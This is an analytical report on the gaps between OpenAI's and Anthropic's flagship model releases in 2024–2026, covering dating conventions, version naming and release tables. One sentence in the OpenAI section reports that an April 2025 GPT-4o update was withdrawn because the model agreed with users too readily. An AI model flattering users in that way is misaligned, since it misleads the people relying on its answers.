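# How quickly the major AI labs released new flagship models in 2024 and 2025

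## What counts as a flagship release, and how gaps are measured

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer questions, write software and do other tasks. A few companies build the most capable ones: OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Elon Musk's xAI (Grok), Meta (Llama) and the Chinese firm DeepSeek. All of them released new models in 2024 and 2025, some many times. This report measures how long each company took to replace its best model.

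This report measures release speed by the number of days between one flagship release and the same developer's next. A flagship is the general-purpose model that a developer presents as its most capable at the time. Both definitions are open to interpretation, which can change the result. For example, according to the research group Epoch AI, which keeps tables of models and their dates, xAI launched Grok 3 on 17 February 2025 but opened it to outside programmers only on 9 April, 51 days later. That difference is longer than the entire gap between GPT-5.1, an OpenAI flagship released in November 2025, and its replacement about four weeks later.

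### Version numbers, tiers and snapshots

Developers choose their own version numbers, and no outside body defines how much progress a new number represents. A later release can even have a lower number, as when OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-4.1 in April. Alongside its GPT models, OpenAI also released a series of reasoning models, o1 and then o3, which it trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

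Most developers sell several sizes, or tiers, of each version. Anthropic's are Haiku (small), Sonnet (middle) and Opus (large). Google's are Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro, and OpenAI labels its smaller models "mini" and "nano". Smaller models cost less and answer faster. The largest tier is usually the flagship, but in June 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet without a new Opus, and the middle tier became its best model. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review that includes a survey of the models available in 2026, notes that a company's most capable tier, its recommended default and its newest cheap model can be different models. This report therefore defines a flagship as the model its developer presents as its best, regardless of the size in its name.

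A model can also change while its name stays the same. Programmers use an identifier to choose a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Many identifiers point to a snapshot, a fixed, dated version of a model. For example, gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613 are the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. Researchers value snapshots because they do not change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of how people's standards for these models have risen, puts the dated snapshots of OpenAI and Anthropic in its strictest class.

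An identifier without a date is a less reliable guide to which model is behind it. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, excluded from their study "rolling aliases", names whose underlying model the vendor updates in place. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced the model behind an identifier without changing the identifier.

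In this report, a model's release date is the first day the public could use it, even if the developer labelled it "preview", "experimental" or "beta". These labels mean that the developer does not yet fully support the model. The developer drops them at general availability, which can come months later. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro as a preview on 19 February 2026, and it was still labelled a preview in September, when Google released the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash as a finished product. Counting only generally available models would have left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the record for more than half a year.

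### Two ways of counting

The new-name count includes a flagship only if it carries a new name or version number. The upgrade count also includes upgraded models that the developer released under an unchanged name. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024, an improved model with the same name on 22 October, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. This is a single gap of 249 days in the new-name count, but two gaps of 124 and 125 days in the upgrade count.

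The new-name count suits predictions of when the next version number will arrive, while the upgrade count measures how often customers got a better model. The upgrade count is more subjective because someone has to decide what qualifies as an upgrade. For example, Epoch AI lists five versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o between May 2024 and March 2025, and the three from 2024 that have a score on its capability index differ by half a point. A change of label alone doesn't add to either count. Epoch treats Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro preview of 5 June 2025 and the stable version of 17 June as one model with one score.

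The mean gap is the sum of the gaps divided by their number, and the median gap is the middle gap when they are sorted by length. A single long gap raises the mean but may not change the median. For example, gaps of 50, 60 and 250 days have a mean of 120 days and a median of 60 days.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of how old the models in published research are, distinguishes calendar distance, the number of days since a model's release, from generational distance, the number and scale of its successors. Days alone do not show how far a model has fallen behind, because one 200-day-old model can be many more releases behind the newest in its family than another.

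Both counts leave out small and fast tiers, variants built only for coding, and the same model run with more computing power, which OpenAI sells as "Pro" and xAI as "Heavy". If these were included, the totals would mostly measure how broad each lab's product range is. The supplement to *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of AI-written code, lists model releases from January 2025 to October 2026. It has five rows for OpenAI in November 2025: three for coding models or groups of them, one for GPT-5.1 Pro, and one for GPT-5.1, the only flagship of the five.

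The counts exclude two OpenAI models that held the highest score in the world on Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number. o1-mini held first place for 96 days from September 2024, and o3-pro for 58 days from June 2025. Excluding o1-mini is a smaller problem than its time in first place suggests, because its estimated score was less than one point above that of o1-preview, the larger model OpenAI released on the same day, and their margins of error overlap almost completely. The rule excludes o3-pro because more computing can raise a score without a new underlying model.

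### One model, several dates

A developer may announce a model before anyone outside the company can use it. It may then offer a preview, add the model to its own app, open API access and declare general availability. The order of these steps varies, and they sometimes happen on the same day. The model's identifier may contain another date, which can be earlier than the public launch.

The gap between two models can look much shorter if it is measured to the second model's announcement rather than its release. OpenAI released the finished version of o1 in ChatGPT on 5 December 2024, after a preview. It announced o1's successor, o3, on 20 December and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. The gap between the two models is therefore 15 days if measured to o3's announcement and 132 days if measured to its release. The shorter figure would give the false impression that customers were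 getting a new best reasoning model every two weeks.

Epoch's table takes the release date of Claude 3 Opus from its identifier, claude-3-opus-20240229, and lists it as 29 February 2024, four days before the model's public release on 4 March. This slightly changes the measured gaps. Epoch's figure for GPT-4's time at the top of Epoch's index is 352 days, but it would be 356 using the public date. The gap from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 108 days by public release and 112 by identifier. The discrepancy is much larger for Claude Opus 4.5, whose identifier contains 1 November 2025, although Anthropic released it on 24 November. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September, and Claude Opus 4.5 is 56 days by release date and 33 by identifier.

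Epoch's table has two date columns, and the right one varies from model to model:

| Model | Date in identifier | Epoch: version release date | Epoch: publication date | First day of public use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 29 Feb 2024 | 4 Mar 2024 | 4 Mar 2024 |
| Grok 3 | none | 9 Apr 2025 | 17 Feb 2025 | 17 Feb 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, stable version | none | 17 Jun 2025 | 5 Jun 2025 | 25 Mar 2025 |
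| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | 20 Dec 2024 | 16 Apr 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 Nov 2025 | 24 Nov 2025 | 24 Nov 2025 | 24 Nov 2025 |

The table gives the first day of use for Gemini 2.5 Pro in a separate row for the experimental version of March, and neither date column in the stable version's row includes it. Anyone who calculates gaps by subtracting successive dates in a single column will therefore get some right and others wrong by months.

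Researchers use conflicting rules to date model releases. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) uses the earliest verifiable public date, including announcements, which would put o3 in December 2024. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) uses the first day developers could call a model through a public API, which would put Grok 3 in April 2025 rather than February. *Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models is Shaped by Human Language* (2026) uses the public release date and disregards API access, which would put Grok 3 in February.

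Some studies date models using OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) copies the months in OpenRouter's listings, so it dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to June 2025, three months after people could first try it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses the first week of traffic on OpenRouter or the date given by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whichever is earlier. All of these rules are defensible for their purposes, but the gap between two releases is meaningful only if both are dated by the same rule.

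### Where the dates come from

The primary record is the developers' own announcements, release notes and change logs. These are scattered, and some entries give a day and month without a year. Kadam gathered them into a table of 338 rows, which lists the first public release the vendor states, whether through the API, a product or downloadable weights (the numbers a model learned in training), and marks previews. The table leaves the date open if no verified source states one.

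The rule is close to the one used for the counts, but the table does not always follow it. It dates Gemini 2.0 Flash to February 2025, when the stable version came out, although Google had released an experimental version on 11 December 2024. The table also starts too late to cover 2024.

Epoch is the main source for that year and for exact days. Its wider dataset, described in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), includes more than two thousand models and is free to download. An older guide to the data, Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, explains that the publication column may hold a model's publication, announcement or release date. Epoch entered the 15th when it knew only the month, and 1 July when it knew only the year, so a date that falls on either of those days needs a second source.

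Other compilations of release dates are less reliable. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) dates Grok 4 to August 2025, while Epoch dates it to 9 July. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) assigned release quarters by hand and calls its release table "the component of the analysis most open to challenge". Many newer model identifiers no longer contain a date, so they are of little help. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses 15 models with undated identifiers, and its table omits the release dates "rather than guess them".

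An error of a day hardly matters when gaps run to weeks or months. Even careful compilers can differ by a day. *Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models is Shaped by Human Language* found both 23 and 24 February 2026 for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Nakajima and Mizuno, who take their dates from vendors' metadata, point out that these dates put each company's versions in the same order as the version numbers do, so only the order between companies depends on the exact day. Rounding to the month does matter. Kadam's table, which gives only months, lists GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December, so the gap could be anywhere from one day to sixty.

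## OpenAI: two model lines, then GPT-5 and quick successors

OpenAI released eight flagship models under new names between May 2024 and December 2025. The gaps between releases ranged from 29 to 122 days, with a mean of 82 and a median of 84.

| Model | Release date | Days since previous flagship | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | – | "our new flagship model" |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 122 | "an early version" of o1 |
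| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 84 | "our smartest model" |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 84 | "our largest and best model for chat yet" |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 48 | "our most powerful reasoning model" |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 | "our next flagship model" |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 | "a smarter, more conversational ChatGPT" |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 | "the most capable model series yet for professional knowledge work" |

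All eight dates come from OpenAI's own pages, though no single page has them all. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* omit half the flagship launches, because they start in July 2024, two months after GPT-4o, and have no launch entry for o1, GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gives the date of GPT-4o, and its *ChatGPT release notes* give the dates of the three GPT-5 models. OpenAI (2024) dated its o1 system card, the safety report that accompanies the model, 5 December. On the same day, Metz (2024) reported in *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT* that subscribers were getting an expanded version of o1.

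Each date is the first day of a rollout that could take weeks. On 27 February, only developers and subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could use GPT-4.5. Subscribers to cheaper plans got it a week later, and large organisations a week after that. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT on 12 November. Its API release is usually dated to 13 November, which makes almost no difference to the gap. The choice of date matters more for o1, which ChatGPT subscribers got on 5 December and developers on 17 December. Dating o1 by its API release would change the two 84-day gaps to 96 and 72 days.

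Two of the eight models, o1 and GPT-4.5, are debatable as separate flagships. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented o1-preview as an early version of o1, and removing the "preview" label would not by itself make o1 a new flagship. But o1 was a different model, which OpenAI's launch post, quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT o1 goes live*, described as faster, more powerful and able to reason about images. GPT-4.5 is debatable because it trailed OpenAI's reasoning models on several tests. Leaving out either model raises the median gap from 84 to 105 days, and leaving out both raises it to 113. OpenAI's typical gap in this period was therefore somewhere between twelve and sixteen weeks.

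### GPT models and reasoning models

From September 2024 to August 2025, OpenAI developed two kinds of flagship model side by side. Its *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) explains that the company improved its GPT models mainly by using more data and computing power for pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. OpenAI made the o-series by adding a great deal of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. This taught the models to write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before answering. The extra steps helped most with mathematics, science and programming, but made answers slower.

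OpenAI (2024) announced the split when it released o1-preview. The company said it was "resetting the counter back to 1" because the model represented a new level of ability, and that it would also keep releasing GPT models. Which of the two was OpenAI's best model depended on the task, and the company conceded that GPT-4o would be more capable for many common uses in the near term. o1-preview could not browse the web or read uploaded files, and subscribers could send it only 30 messages a week at first.

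The table combines both lines into one sequence, which makes OpenAI look faster than it was for many of its customers. Those who used ChatGPT mostly for writing and conversation waited 290 days from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, and another 161 for GPT-5. Those who wanted a reasoning model waited 84 days from o1-preview to o1, another 132 for o3, and another 113 for GPT-5. The gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 was shorter than any of these, at 48 days, because the two models belonged to different lines and neither replaced the other.

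OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o without renaming it, so the 290-day wait was not as bad as it looks. OpenAI lists general updates to the model in August, September and November 2024 and in January, March and April 2025. The January update moved the end of the model's training data from November 2023 to June 2024. OpenAI withdrew the April update after four days because the model had started agreeing with users too readily.

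Only the updates of 12 August and 3 September 2024 came while GPT-4o was still the flagship. OpenAI described the first as "not a new frontier-class model", and the second mainly improved how GPT-4o used uploaded files and its memory of past conversations. Neither is a strong candidate for the upgrade count, and nor are OpenAI's changes to GPT-5 in August and October 2025, which gave it a warmer tone and better responses to people in distress. OpenAI's upgrade count is therefore the same as its new-name count.

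### Why GPT-4.1 came after GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5's number reflected its size, which OpenAI described as its largest so far and the next step after GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in scaling up pre-training. Its size made it expensive to run, and at launch OpenAI said that it was "not a replacement for GPT‑4o" and might not stay in the API for long. OpenAI opened the model to cheaper plans soon after launch, but by August 2025 it again offered it only to Pro subscribers, citing a shortage of the processors that run its models.

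GPT-4.1 was a cheaper model for developers, released in the API on 14 April 2025 and in ChatGPT a month later. OpenAI called it "a specialized model that excels at coding tasks" and compared it with GPT-4o. In April, OpenAI also announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API because GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many tasks at a much lower price. Judging by OpenAI's descriptions, the version numbers probably reflect the models' scale rather than their release order, with GPT-4.1 a modest step up from GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 a larger one.

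GPT-4.1 is not in the table because OpenAI presented it as a specialized model. Including it would split the 48 days between GPT-4.5 and o3 into gaps of 46 days and 2 days. The mean gap would fall from 82 days to 72, even though GPT-4.1 offered nothing new to customers who wanted OpenAI's best general-purpose model.

It is less clear whether GPT-4.5 counts as a flagship model. In OpenAI's own results, the small reasoning model o3-mini beat it by 87.3% to 36.7% on a mathematics competition and by 79.7% to 71.4% on a set of science questions. GPT-4.5 did better on a multilingual test and on one of two programming tests. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) reported that it already lagged behind competitors' models in capability. According to *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (Campus Technology, 2025), OpenAI said that GPT-4.5 was not a "frontier model".

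GPT-4.5 counts as a flagship here because it is a general-purpose model. OpenAI called it "a more general-purpose, innately smarter model" than o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI (2025) drew the same contrast in the system card, describing the reasoning models as focused on science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

### The merger of the two lines

On 12 February 2025, fifteen days before the release of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company would combine the two lines in GPT-5, a system that would set its own reasoning time. He wrote that GPT-4.5 would be OpenAI's last model without a chain of thought, and that GPT-5 would include o3, which OpenAI would no longer release separately.

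The technical case for merging the two lines was that the two kinds of training add to each other. OpenAI expected a model with more knowledge from pre-training to be a better starting point for reasoning. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* described GPT-4.5 as possibly OpenAI's last non-reasoning model and a possible basis for a later reasoning one. A merger would also help customers, who had to choose from a growing number of models with confusing names.

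The plan lasted less than two months. On 4 April, Altman announced that OpenAI would release o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, after all, and that GPT-5 would follow in a few months. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April and GPT-5 on 7 August. If OpenAI had kept to the February plan and still released GPT-5 on 7 August, the table would have one gap of 161 days instead of two gaps of 48 and 113 days. A change in product plans can therefore alter a lab's measured pace even if the speed of its research stays the same.

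GPT-5 brought the two lines together under one name but kept separate models. OpenAI described it as "a single auto-switching system", in which a program called a router sent easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a reasoning model. Paying customers could also pick the reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, directly. Within five days OpenAI added a choice between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and put GPT-4o back on the main menu for all paying customers. Those customers could also turn on a setting that brought back o3 and GPT-4.1.

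OpenAI separated the two halves further in later versions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each came as an Instant model and a Thinking model, released together. With GPT-5.2, OpenAI stopped switching free users to the reasoning model automatically. In March 2026 it gave the two halves different version numbers, releasing GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March and GPT-5.4 Thinking two days later.

Quick successors also shortened the time models stayed in ChatGPT. OpenAI kept GPT-4o there for 641 days, apart from a brief removal when GPT-5 arrived, but withdrew GPT-5 after 190 days and GPT-5.1 after 119. By 2026, its general policy was to keep a model in ChatGPT for 90 days after releasing a successor, so a shorter gap between releases gave customers less time with each model.

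### The 877 days from GPT-4 to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and GPT-5 877 days later, on 7 August 2025, but it released six other flagships in between: GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, then GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3. The average gap between consecutive releases was 125 days. The longest was the 237 days between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and every gap from GPT-4o onwards was about half that or less.

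OpenAI's naming obscured these releases in different ways. OpenAI kept the 4 in GPT-4o because the model's main advances were in speed, price, vision and speech. The company said that GPT-4o matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, at twice the speed and half the price in the API, and called it "a GPT‑4 level model" that many more people could use. The label fairly described its text ability but gave customers little sign that the model was newly trained.

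The o-series names made progress even harder to see, because OpenAI restarted the numbering at 1, and anyone following only the GPT numbers would have missed the largest change of the period. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI's new reasoning model solved 83% of the problems, while GPT-4o solved 13%. OpenAI then went straight from o1 to o3, skipping o2, which is the name of a mobile phone network.

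When GPT-5 came out, the public already had most of the advances in it. Subscribers had been using o3 for 113 days and GPT-4.5 for five months. GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4 had built up across seven releases, while its improvement over o3 came from just one. Much of the argument about whether GPT-5 was a big step depended on which of those two models people compared it with.

OpenAI then began releasing flagships more often, with smaller increases in version number. It released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 within 126 days of GPT-5, about the average time it had taken to release one flagship between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 877 days between GPT-4 and GPT-5 are a poor measure of how often OpenAI releases a better model, and whole-number gaps became even less useful once OpenAI gave each new flagship its own decimal version number.

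### The "code red" of December 2025

The 29 days between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were OpenAI's shortest gap in these two years, and the only one with public evidence of a changed launch date. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, six days after GPT-5.1, to strong reviews. On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. According to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, he told employees to postpone plans for ChatGPT advertising and focus on improving the models.

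Four days later the technology news site The Verge, citing people familiar with OpenAI's plans, reported that the company had moved the release of GPT-5.2 from later in December to as early as 9 December. OpenAI released it on 11 December. That day Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the launch was not a direct result of the memo. Simo said that the extra resources had helped but were not the reason for the timing, and that OpenAI had been working on the model for many months.

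Much of the press coverage shows only the order of events. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils More Advanced Model as Race With Google Heats Up* (2025) placed the launch "weeks after" Gemini 3 had put OpenAI on the defensive. Swagath (2025), in *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.2 improvements*, went a little further and tied the release to Altman's decision to speed up development. Neither account includes an originally planned launch date that OpenAI abandoned, which would be needed to show that the company hurried.

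The Verge's report does include one, which makes it the most useful evidence that the date moved. But it relies on unnamed people describing an internal schedule that OpenAI never published. The launch came two days after the reported target, which suggests that these people knew the new schedule but does not prove that they were right about the old one. Simo spoke on the record and knew the plans firsthand, but had a reason to play down any suggestion that OpenAI was rushing out a product under pressure from Google.

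The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI could have worked on GPT-5.2 for months and still launched it a week or two early. Only ten days passed between the memo and the release, far too few to train and test a new flagship from scratch. GPT-5.2 also had newer training data than its predecessor, up to August 2025, so OpenAI must have been building it well before Altman wrote the memo. The memo could have changed only the launch date and perhaps the final preparations.

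The possible effect on the release record is also small. If OpenAI had originally planned to launch "later in December", the latest possible date was 31 December, 49 days after GPT-5.1. That gap would still have been shorter than all but one of the others in the table. OpenAI's mean gap would rise from 82 days to 85, and the median would stay at 84. Competition from Google may have brought the launch forward by up to 20 days, but OpenAI was going to replace GPT-5.1 quickly anyway.

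The pause in advertising was also brief. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, ten weeks after the memo.

### OpenAI's flagships in 2026

The dates up to September come from OpenAI's notes, and "by" marks a model's first mention there if they have no entry for its launch. The notes end on 30 October, so the date for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranked the model on 17 November in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*

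- GPT-5.4: 5 March
- GPT-5.5: by 5 May
- GPT-5.6: by 6 August
- GPT-6 Astra: 3 September, at first for a limited set of organisations
- GPT-6.2 Astra: by 17 November

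## Anthropic: gaps that shrank from four months to two

Anthropic released eight flagship models between March 2024 and November 2025, one of them under its predecessor's name. The first four were about four months apart, and the last three were about two months apart.

| Model | Release date | Gap in days, upgrade count | Gap in days, new-name count | Anthropic's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
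| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | – | – | the Claude 3 family's "most intelligent model" |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 108 | 108 | "our most intelligent model yet" |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 22 October 2024 | 124 | not counted | "an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet" |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 125 | 249 | "our most intelligent model yet" |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 87 | 87 | "our most powerful model yet" |
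| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 | 75 | "an incremental update to Claude Opus 4" |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 55 | 55 | "the highest intelligence across most tasks" |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 56 | 56 | "our most intelligent model" |

The upgrade count gives a mean gap of 90 days and a median of 87. Leaving out the October 2024 model merges two fairly long gaps into one very long one, which raises the mean to 105 days but lowers the median to 81.

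Seven of the dates come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, a developer changelog that starts in May 2024. The date for Claude 3 Opus comes from the company's press release, which the trade publication AIwire reprinted as *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024). Anthropic usually released a new model in its apps and its API on the same day, so choosing between app and API dates affects its gaps less than OpenAI's. The dates in the models' identifiers give gaps of 112, 124, 120, 84, 83, 55 and 33 days, which show the same fall.

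### How the flagship role moved between tiers

Anthropic introduced the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus tiers with Claude 3 in March 2024. *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, a blog post by the software developer Simon Willison (2024), lists input prices of $0.25 for Haiku, $3 for Sonnet and $15 for Opus per million tokens, the pieces of words in which developers measure text. Output cost five times as much as input in every tier.

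The tier names rank models only within one generation. A new Sonnet is normally weaker than the Opus of its own generation, but it can be better than the previous Opus. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first example. Anthropic reported at the launch that it beat Claude 3 Opus on a wide range of tests and ran twice as fast. Willison (2024) pointed out in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that the new model cost the same as the old Sonnet, a fifth of the price of Opus.

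Sonnet models were Anthropic's flagships for 336 days. Opus became the flagship line again on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 together. Anthropic said that Sonnet 4 did not match Opus 4 "in most domains", although Sonnet 4 scored slightly higher on one well-known programming test.

Anthropic's flagship changed twice more that autumn. Sonnet 4.5 was better than the previous flagship at a fifth of the cost, according to *Mike Krieger on building Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview that Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, gave on the day of the release. Eight weeks later Opus 4.5 replaced it, and no Sonnet has been the flagship since. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic cut the price of its top tier by two-thirds, to $5 for input and $25 for output (*Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*).

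Haiku models improved in the same way but never became the flagship. In late 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku matched Claude 3 Opus on many tests, but Anthropic already had a better model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### The October 2024 upgrade and the jump to 3.7

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 kept the old model's name, price and speed. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports improvements across the board, including a rise from 33.4% to 49.0% on a test of real programming problems. These gains make it a much stronger candidate for the upgrade count than OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o.

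Developers could tell the two Sonnets apart by their identifiers, but people using the Claude app had only the shared name to go by. Anthropic had said that it would change a model's identifier after any update, as Willison (2024) recorded that June in *Anthropic release notes*. The original model's identifier ended in 20240620 and the upgrade's in 20241022, and developers could keep using the original for another year.

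Anthropic released its next flagship, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. Its release notes give no reason for skipping 3.6, but the company may have avoided that number because many users had been calling the October model "Claude 3.6" to avoid confusion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could either answer at once or reason step by step first, combining in one model what OpenAI was then selling as two separate lines.

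If Anthropic had called the October upgrade Claude 3.6 Sonnet, its two counts would be identical.

### The Claude 3.5 Opus that never came

When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said it would release Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Opus "later this year". It released Haiku on 4 November but never released Opus. Anthropic's 22 October announcement covered Sonnet and Haiku but did not mention Opus, and Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, wrote that day that Anthropic might have cancelled the model.

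Customers waited 444 days between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and Opus 4. "We haven't had an Opus model in a while," Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Opus 4 launch, according to Willison's notes from the event in *Live blog* (2025).

There is some evidence of technical trouble. *AI long-distance runner*, an article on the German technology site heise online, reported that Anthropic had struggled for a while to make decisive progress with its strongest model and had updated the other tiers in the meantime. NBC Miami reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told an interviewer the Claude 4 models had been "definitely a struggle internally", partly because of new training infrastructure. But his remark about Claude 4 does not show whether Anthropic trained a Claude 3.5 Opus and found it disappointing, or dropped the plan earlier because the upgraded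 Sonnet was good enough.

Part of Anthropic's apparent acceleration may come from not having released Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024. Suppose Anthropic had released it on the last day of that year, and it had been better than the upgraded Sonnet but not as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 125-day gap between the two Sonnets would then have split into gaps of 70 and 55 days, about as short as those of late 2025.

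### How much Anthropic sped up

Anthropic's gaps were shorter after February 2025 than before, whichever count one uses. The last four gaps, of 87, 75, 55 and 56 days, were all shorter than any gap before them.

The size of the change depends on the count. In the upgrade count, the average gap fell from 119 days up to the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 68 days afterwards, a drop of 43%. In the new-name count, it fell from 179 days to 68, a drop of 62%. Comparing only the longest new-name gap (249 days) with the last (56 days) exaggerates the change, suggesting that Anthropic more than quadrupled its pace, because customers received a better model in October 2024, during the longer gap.

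The gaps in the upgrade count shortened only between February and September 2025. The first three had grown slightly, from 108 days to 124 and then 125, and the last two gaps were almost the same length.

Opus 4.1 is the most debatable entry from that period, since Anthropic called it incremental. It belongs in the table because it had a new number and Anthropic's *Release notes* for its apps called it the company's "most capable model for complex reasoning, analysis, and creative tasks". Without it, the gaps after Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be 87, 130 and 56 days. They would average 91 days, still below the earlier average of 119, but the gaps would no longer divide cleanly into long ones followed by short ones.

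The Sonnet tier on its own barely sped up. Its models came out 108, 124, 125, 87 and 130 days apart from Claude 3 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5, and the next two gaps, to Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 in 2026, were 141 and 133 days. Opus came back in 2025, and with two tiers taking turns as the best model, Anthropic could release a new flagship every two months while each tier moved more slowly. Customers who stayed with Sonnet for its price therefore didn't get new models much faster, though those who always bought the best Claude did.

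Shorter gaps also did little to reduce how long developers could use each model. Anthropic kept the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its API for 371 days, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 360 and Opus 4 for 389. Because new flagships came out faster, developers had more to choose from at once. Anthropic removed models from its apps sooner, dropping Opus 4.1 from the model menu after 164 days.

### What Anthropic said about its schedule

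According to McKay's *Anthropic Launches Claude 3 Model Family With Breakthrough Capabilities*, Anthropic planned in March 2024 to update the Claude 3 family frequently over the following months. By 18 June, Willison could find no sign that the company had updated any of the three models. Two days later, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a new generation rather than an update to Claude 3.

In its June 2024 launch post, Anthropic said it aimed to substantially improve the balance of intelligence, speed and cost "every few months". The next two flagships took about four months each, which is consistent with that aim, as almost any gap under half a year would be.

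The company was more specific about a change of pace in May 2025, when it launched Claude 4 and announced that it was "shifting to more frequent model updates", as quoted in the TechCrunch article *Anthropic’s new Claude 4 AI models can reason over many steps*. Amodei also hinted on stage that a 4.1 family would probably follow, and Opus 4.1 came out 75 days later. The three gaps before the announcement averaged 112 days, and the three after it averaged 62. Because Anthropic announced the change in advance, the shorter gaps look more like deliberate policy than luck.

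An analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Anthropic intros next generation of Claude AI models* said at the time that Anthropic seemed to take a "measured approach" compared with OpenAI and Google, which released models more often. But Anthropic released three more flagships over the next six months.

By October 2025 Anthropic's executives were discussing how the company had accelerated its model development. Krieger did so on an episode of the Big Technology Podcast, *Anthropic Chief Product Officer* (2025), whose description mentions the company's use of internal tools to move fast.

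Anthropic was developing several models at once, so the gap between two releases can be much shorter than the time either model took to make. Kaplan said in May 2025 that the company had been training the Claude 4 models since the previous year, which means work on them began at least 142 days before their release and well before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February.

### Anthropic's flagships in 2026

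Anthropic added a tier above Opus in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. The list of flagships therefore omits Opus 5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as "not more capable overall" than Fable 5, and Opus 5.5, which Anthropic said performed at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. It also omits Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered in April only to invited organisations. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 three days after its launch and restored it on 1 July. The numbers in brackets are days since the previous flagship.

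- Claude Opus 4.6: 5 February (73)
- Claude Opus 4.7: 16 April (70)
- Claude Opus 4.8: 28 May (42)
- Claude Fable 5: 9 June (12)
- Claude Opus 5: 24 July (not a flagship)
- Claude Fable 5.1: 1 September (84)
- Claude Opus 5.5: 22 September (not a flagship)
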